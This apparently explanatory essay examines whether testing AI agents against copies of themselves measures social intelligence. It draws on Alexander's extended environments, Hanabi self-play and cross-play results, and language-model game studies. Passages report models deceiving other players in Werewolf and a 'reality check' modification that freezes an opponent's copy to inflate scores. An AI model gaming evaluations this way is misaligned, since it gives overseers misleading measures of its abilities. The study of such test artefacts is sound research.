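The extension helps more with randomly generated tests. When the agent under test is intelligent, the extended language has a one-character name for an intelligent program, and Alexander's rarity assumption excludes such languages. But the language is fair to all agents, because the name refers to whichever one is taking the test. If one of the language's 32 equally likely instructions called the agent, about 96% of random 100-instruction programs would contain at least one call. Most of those calls would probably serve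 no purpose, and nobody has shown that a reasonable share of the programs would be games worth playing.

People who write tests by hand benefit most. They choose which tests to include and can count them all equally, so a weight of 2^−500 is irrelevant to them. Alexander and colleagues have published an open-source library of extended environments, including a sequence-prediction contest in which the agent competes against a copy of its own program. The examiner doesn't have to choose a partner or keep an old one running, and the opponent improves whenever the agents do. These advantages matter more than saving a few gigabytes of code, because capable models are now easy to obtain as partners.

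### Who can take the test

The examiner has to be able to run extra copies of the agent. Alexander and colleagues' software gives the environment a template from which it can create as many untrained copies as it needs and train each one differently. The copies must not interfere with one another, as they would if they all stored what they had learnt in the same file. Two copies with the same training can still make different random choices, so Alexander and colleagues suggest that all copies could read from one list of random numbers that the program generates in advance. This is necessary when the test depends on what the agent itself would have done, but a copy that serves only as a partner can make its own random choices.

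If tests may not read the agent's code, the examiner doesn't need it. A model available only as an online service can play both sides of a game in two separate sessions, as long as the sessions share no memory and the owner does not change the model between sessions.

People cannot take these tests. Alexander considers it "virtually impossible" to build an oracle that predicts what a particular person would do in arbitrary situations. Even a perfect genetic clone would not be enough, because a person's actions also depend on a lifetime of learning. Other animals cannot take the tests for the same reason.

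This is a considerable retreat from Hernández-Orallo and Dowe's aim in 2010, which was a test for any biological or artificial system, present or future. They hoped for a single class of environments that could evaluate adults, children, robots, software agents, chimpanzees and dolphins. Alexander's method suits only the software agents and those robots whose software can run in a second body or a simulated one. To compare a person with a program at negotiating, an examiner would still have to give both the same separate partners, and the choice of partners could again determine which scores higher.

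## Does playing with a copy measure social intelligence?

Alexander expects some readers to object that there is nothing social about playing with one's own clone. Alexander replies that an agent's actions depend on its whole history as well as its program, so two instances with different histories can behave like different individuals.

### A copy with a different upbringing

The test-case could, for example, give the clone 50 years of random stimuli before a game of chess. Alexander suggests that an agent anything like a person might not realise its opponent was a clone. The argument relies on a strict definition from David Silver and colleagues, in which the agent is only the part that makes decisions and its body belongs to the environment. Alexander counts the brain as part of the body, so a clone of the decision-maker needn't share the original's memories, or whatever part of its personality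 depends on them.

This works better for a simple learning program than for a language model. The simple program starts almost blank, so its history can make a large difference. A language model gets nearly all its abilities from training. A copy needs that training to hold a conversation, and then it differs from the original only in its instructions and in what it has read during the session.

Alexander also argues that a copy is a fairer partner than one built on foreign technology. An opponent made from a huge neural network, for example, would bias the test towards neural networks. Similarly, it would be arbitrary to judge humans and Martians by how well they raise each other's babies, but appropriate to judge them by how well they raise their own. Using copies removes this bias, but the tasks may not be equally hard. A species whose young can feed themselves at birth would score well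 on parenting with very little skill.

The worked example is a short Python program for Paper-Rock-Scissors. Assuming a win earns 1, a draw 0 and a loss −1, it runs as follows.

1. It creates an untrained clone of the agent to serve as the opponent, and shows both players "paper" as their first observation.
2. The agent picks a move. The clone picks one too, having seen only the agent's previous move.
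3. The program works out the agent's reward.
4. It trains the clone on the round from the clone's side, with the opposite reward.
5. It repeats step 4 with the same data, so the clone trains twice per move.
6. It gives the agent its reward and shows it the clone's move. The next round begins at step 2.

Alexander expects the extra training to give the clone a different personality, "except in some degenerate cases". For Q-learning, the second training step works much like a higher learning rate. If one step moves an estimate 10% of the way towards a new result, two steps move it 19%. The clone updates its estimates nearly twice as fast, which makes its personality only slightly different.

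Some ordinary agents are also degenerate cases. One example is a Q-learner whose table starts at zero and which always chooses the action with the highest entry, taking the first on its list if there is a tie. In the first round, it and its clone make the same move and draw. The reward is 0, so the table stays at zero no matter how often the program repeats the training, and the two draw every round.

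More varied training would help. Alexander imagines a program, still short, that contains whole communities of clones, each with a different history. The clones could have very different habits, but they would all learn by the same method and so share any blind spot in it.

### Every agent meets a different opponent

In rock-paper-scissors, an agent that always plays paper draws every round against its clone and scores 0. A good learner faces an opponent that learns the same lessons faster, so it may lose more rounds than it wins and score below 0. The agent that never learns would then rank above the one that does. A fixed opponent that could spot a habit would reverse this order, because it would play scissors every round against the agent that always plays paper.

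Training the clone only once per move would be worse. Two deterministic copies that start alike make the same first move and get the same reward and observation, so they keep making the same moves and draw every round. Every deterministic agent would score 0. Agents that choose randomly can win or lose individual rounds, but their expected score is also 0, because the players are interchangeable and one player's gain is the other's loss. The same holds for any symmetric zero-sum game. All the information in the Paper-Rock-Scissors score therefore comes from the second training step, and it concerns how much extra practice helps the agent's opponent.

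An examiner could reverse the handicap by training the clone on only every other move. A good learner should then win, but an agent that plays badly until it has had a lot of practice might win too.

An agent that picks its moves at random also averages 0 against any opponent. In a footnote, Alexander denies that this makes the example trivial, since a good agent should explore alternatives to random play in case its opponent has a weakness. Exploring is generally a good idea, and a learner soon averages close to 1 against an opponent that always plays rock. But a random player's clone has no weakness to find, so in this test the random player scores higher than any learner that loses to its own clone.

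Averaging over many tests would lower the score of an agent that always plays paper, because it would do badly in other tests. But averaging doesn't help when all the tests favour the same kind of agent. In the prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs used earlier, an agent that always stays silent earns 0.33 per round with its copy, the same as an agent that starts silent and then repeats its partner's last move. Against a partner that always blames, the first agent gets −1 every round, while the second averages close to −0.33. More games of this type against copies would not reveal the difference, because neither agent would meet an exploitative partner.

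Language models differ enough in how cooperative they are for the choice of partner to matter. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) reports that models play competitive games in similar ways but differ 48-fold in how much they cooperate. A model's developer explains more of the variation in cooperation and trust than its size or reasoning ability does. A model tested with copies of itself would therefore be graded with partners as cooperative or selfish as it is.

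*SocialGym* (2026) includes the game Werewolf, in which a hidden minority of werewolves has to deceive the other players. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini won 89% of its games as the werewolves against other models, but only 37% when it played both sides. The older and weaker GPT-4o-mini won 77% as the werewolves against itself. GPT-5-mini is probably also much better at catching liars, so its lower win rate in self-play doesn't mean it is worse at deception.

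### Social skill or self-knowledge

Alexander and colleagues first used environments that simulate the agent to measure what they call self-reflection, rather than social intelligence. Their measure is Legg and Hutter's sum with extended environments in place of ordinary ones, and with total rewards between −1 and 1. They argue that the rewards depend on what the agent would do in situations that haven't occurred, so an agent can do well on average only if it considers what it would do in them.

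In their "Tempting Button" environment, the agent sees a button on a quarter of its turns, at random. It gets 1 for pushing the button and −1 for not pushing it. On the other turns its action makes no difference. Instead, the environment uses a copy of the agent to check whether it would have pushed a button had there been one, and gives −1 if so and 1 if not. Always pushing therefore earns 0.25 − 0.75 = −0.5 per turn on average, and never pushing earns +0.5. More generally, an agent that pushes a fraction p of the buttons earns 0.5 − p.

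Alexander and colleagues ran Q-learning and three standard methods based on neural networks for 100,000 steps and repeated the test with five sets of random numbers. The last column follows from the formula.

| Agent | Average reward per turn | Buttons pushed (implied) |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | −0.449 | 95% |
| DQN | −0.467 | 97% |
| A2C | −0.498 | nearly 100% |
| PPO | −0.242 | 74% |

All four scored worse than an agent that decided by coin toss, which would average 0. PPO's better score doesn't necessarily mean that it had begun to learn the rule, since an agent that pushed three out of every four buttons at random would score about the same.

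The agent is alone in this environment, and the copy is used to predict its behavior. This resembles Newcomb's problem, a puzzle in which a predictor fills a box according to what it expects you to choose. *Pseudo-visibility* (Alexander and Pedersen, 2021) traces the idea of environments that simulate agents back to that puzzle. In the sequence-prediction contest from the same software library, by contrast, the copy is a real opponent.

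Some environments fall in between. Alexander and Pedersen describe a computer game in which a guard can see the player but has learnt to ignore him. During training, the environment simulates what the guard would have done if the player had been invisible, and penalises any difference. If the player gets close to the treasure, the guard may decide that reacting to him is worth the penalty. The situation is social, but the guard is interacting with the player, and the simulation is only used for comparison. Alexander leaves open the problem of how to pick out the social environments. One rough way would be to put a different agent in the copy's role. Paper-Rock-Scissors would still be a game for two, while in the Tempting Button three-quarters of the agent's rewards would depend on another agent it couldn't influence.

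An agent can raise its score even in a social game without treating anyone differently. Alexander and colleagues describe a modification called the "reality check", which makes an agent compare the actions in its history with those it would have taken. If they differ, the agent freezes, repeating its first action from then on. In ordinary environments, including any that contain other agents, the actions always match, so the modification changes nothing. In extended environments it can help, because a frozen copy is easy to predict. It significantly improved DQN and PPO in two versions of a pole-balancing task with added penalties based on a copy's behaviour.

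A deterministic learner could also win the Paper-Rock-Scissors test because of the reality check. The clone passes the check on its first training step, since the data contain the move it has just made. If that step changes its preferred move, the second step presents a move it would no longer make, so it freezes and repeats its opening move for the rest of the game. The agent trains once per round and never freezes, and it then only has to beat an opponent that always plays the same move. Its near-perfect score would not measure how well it plays against a separately built opponent.

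### Partners that trained together

Researchers who train agents for cooperative games can measure how well a copy stands in for a stranger. They compare self-play, in which an agent plays with copies of itself, with cross-play, in which it plays with agents from other training runs. *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs* (Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues, 2025) gives a small example of how scores in the two can differ. Two players simultaneously choose one of three options. They get 2 points each if both choose the first or both choose the second, −2 if one chooses the first and the other the second, and 1 if either chooses the third. An agent that always chooses the first option scores 2 with its copy, but averages 0 with strangers if half of them always choose the first and half the second. An agent that always chooses the third scores 1 with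 everybody, but would rank below the first agent in a test with copies.

Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, found the same thing on a large scale in Hanabi, a card game in which players see everyone's cards but their own and have to help one another with a limited supply of hints. A perfect score is 25. The researchers trained 12 agents with each of four methods, all based on an algorithm called SAD, and paired agents trained with the same method.

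| Training method | Self-play | Cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| SAD with Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| SAD with an extra prediction task | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| SAD with both | 24.06 | 22.07 |

The self-play scores differ by less than 0.2, while the cross-play scores range from failure to near-mastery. The SAD agents had developed private codes. One agent used a hint about a certain colour to mean "discard your first card", but another took the same hint to mean "play your second". Other-Play discourages such codes by shuffling the colours separately for each player during training, so no colour can acquire a special meaning.

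Hu and colleagues also asked 20 members of a board game club to play one game with their best Other-Play agent and one with a leading self-play agent. The people averaged 15.75 with the Other-Play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent, although the self-play agent scored 23.99 with a copy of itself.

Self-play can even rank two methods in the opposite order from cross-play. In three-player Hanabi, *Off-Belief Learning* (2021) reports that Other-Play scores 23.98 in self-play, while the simplest version of the paper's own method scores 20.52. In cross-play, the new method scores 20.41 and Other-Play scores 17.36. The new method also does slightly better with a human-like bot.

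In self-play, these agents played with the same partner they had trained with throughout. The clone in Alexander's listing starts untrained, so it has no private code at first, although the agent and its clone could develop one during a long cooperative test. A copy of a fully trained agent would already share that agent's codes.

Training can also close the gap between self-play and cross-play. Forkel and colleagues strongly rewarded agents for keeping their choices varied while they learnt, which made the two scores almost equal in Hanabi. But in Yokai, another cooperative game, a reward large enough to make all training runs agree produced extremely poor players. *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* (Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 implementations of Other-Play in Yokai. Agents from separate runs of one implementation scored 4.89 together, and agents from different implementations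 scored 4.85. The result covers only one game and one method, but it suggests that examiners could, as a compromise, retrain the agent from a new random start and use the resulting agent as its partner. A run in Yokai takes up to nine hours on one graphics processor, but retraining a large language model would cost far too much.

### Language models among copies and strangers

Anyone can make a copy of a language model in seconds by opening a second session. In *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning*, Ramesh, Jayakumar and colleagues (2026) had 17 models play Hanabi in teams of two to five copies. They then mixed two of the models, Grok 3 Mini and o4-mini, in a version of the test where the models had to keep track of the game themselves. Grok 3 Mini had averaged 14.9 with its copies and o4-mini 11.3. Teams of one Grok 3 Mini and one to four o4-minis scored in between. In this case, a model's scores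 with its copies did predict how mixed teams would score, perhaps because the two models had never trained together and had no private code that would fail with a different partner. Ramesh and colleagues call the evidence preliminary, and it comes from a single pair of models.

Copies that reason alike tend to reach the same answer, which helps when they have to make the same choice but hurts when they have to choose differently. *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026) tested copies that were told they faced the same model but couldn't communicate. In most types of two-player game, many models beat the score of a Nash equilibrium, in which neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. Open-weight models scored below it in games that required the players to choose differently, and most models did so in larger team games. A model that scores well with copies of itself may not do as well with a partner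 that reasons differently.

A model can also behave well with its copy but quite differently with other models. *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026) paired models in four games, with ten repetitions of each setting. In the prisoner's dilemma, the larger models always cooperated with their copies and with one another. Each ended up in mutual defection when paired with an 8-billion-parameter model that defected. It is sensible for a model to defend itself against a defector, but playing with a cooperative copy doesn't test whether it will.

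General dispositions seem to carry over better from copies to other partners. *Social Behavior Among Autonomous AI* (2026) placed four older models in simulated networks. Mistral and Llama 3 cooperated most of the time, both with copies of themselves and in groups of different models, while Phi-3 and Gemma 3 cooperated less in both settings. But these results only show how often the models cooperated, and a model can cooperate constantly and still do badly.

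*OpenSocialJax* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, 2026) measured the rewards agents earned in games. In one game, five agents collect apples that grow only if somebody cleans a river, and cleaning earns nothing. The agents also have to discover which tools work. When each team was five copies of one model, Claude Opus 5.5 did best. In a team of five different models, one cooperative agent kept the apples growing but reduced its own reward by doing so. Testing a model with copies of itself can't show how it fares when its partners are less willing than it is to share the work.

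The result also depends on what the examiner tells the models. Long and Teplica (2025), in *The AI in the Mirror*, used a game in which each player receives 10 points per round and may put some into a common pool, which grows by 60% before the players share it equally. In one study, four copies of a model played together for 20 rounds. The experimenters told some groups that they were playing with other AI agents and other groups that they were playing with themselves. Only this information differed between the groups.

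Claude Sonnet 4, instructed to put the common good first, contributed up to 2.5 points more per round when it knew it was playing with copies of itself. Qwen3, instructed to maximise its own payoff, responded similarly. Llama 4 contributed less under that same selfish instruction, and GPT-4o showed no significant change. In an earlier two-player study, most models with the common-good instruction contributed less when they were falsely told they were playing themselves. Alexander's test-cases simulate the agent secretly. An examiner who reveals the copy would need to reveal it to every agent, and even then this could raise one agent's score and lower another's.
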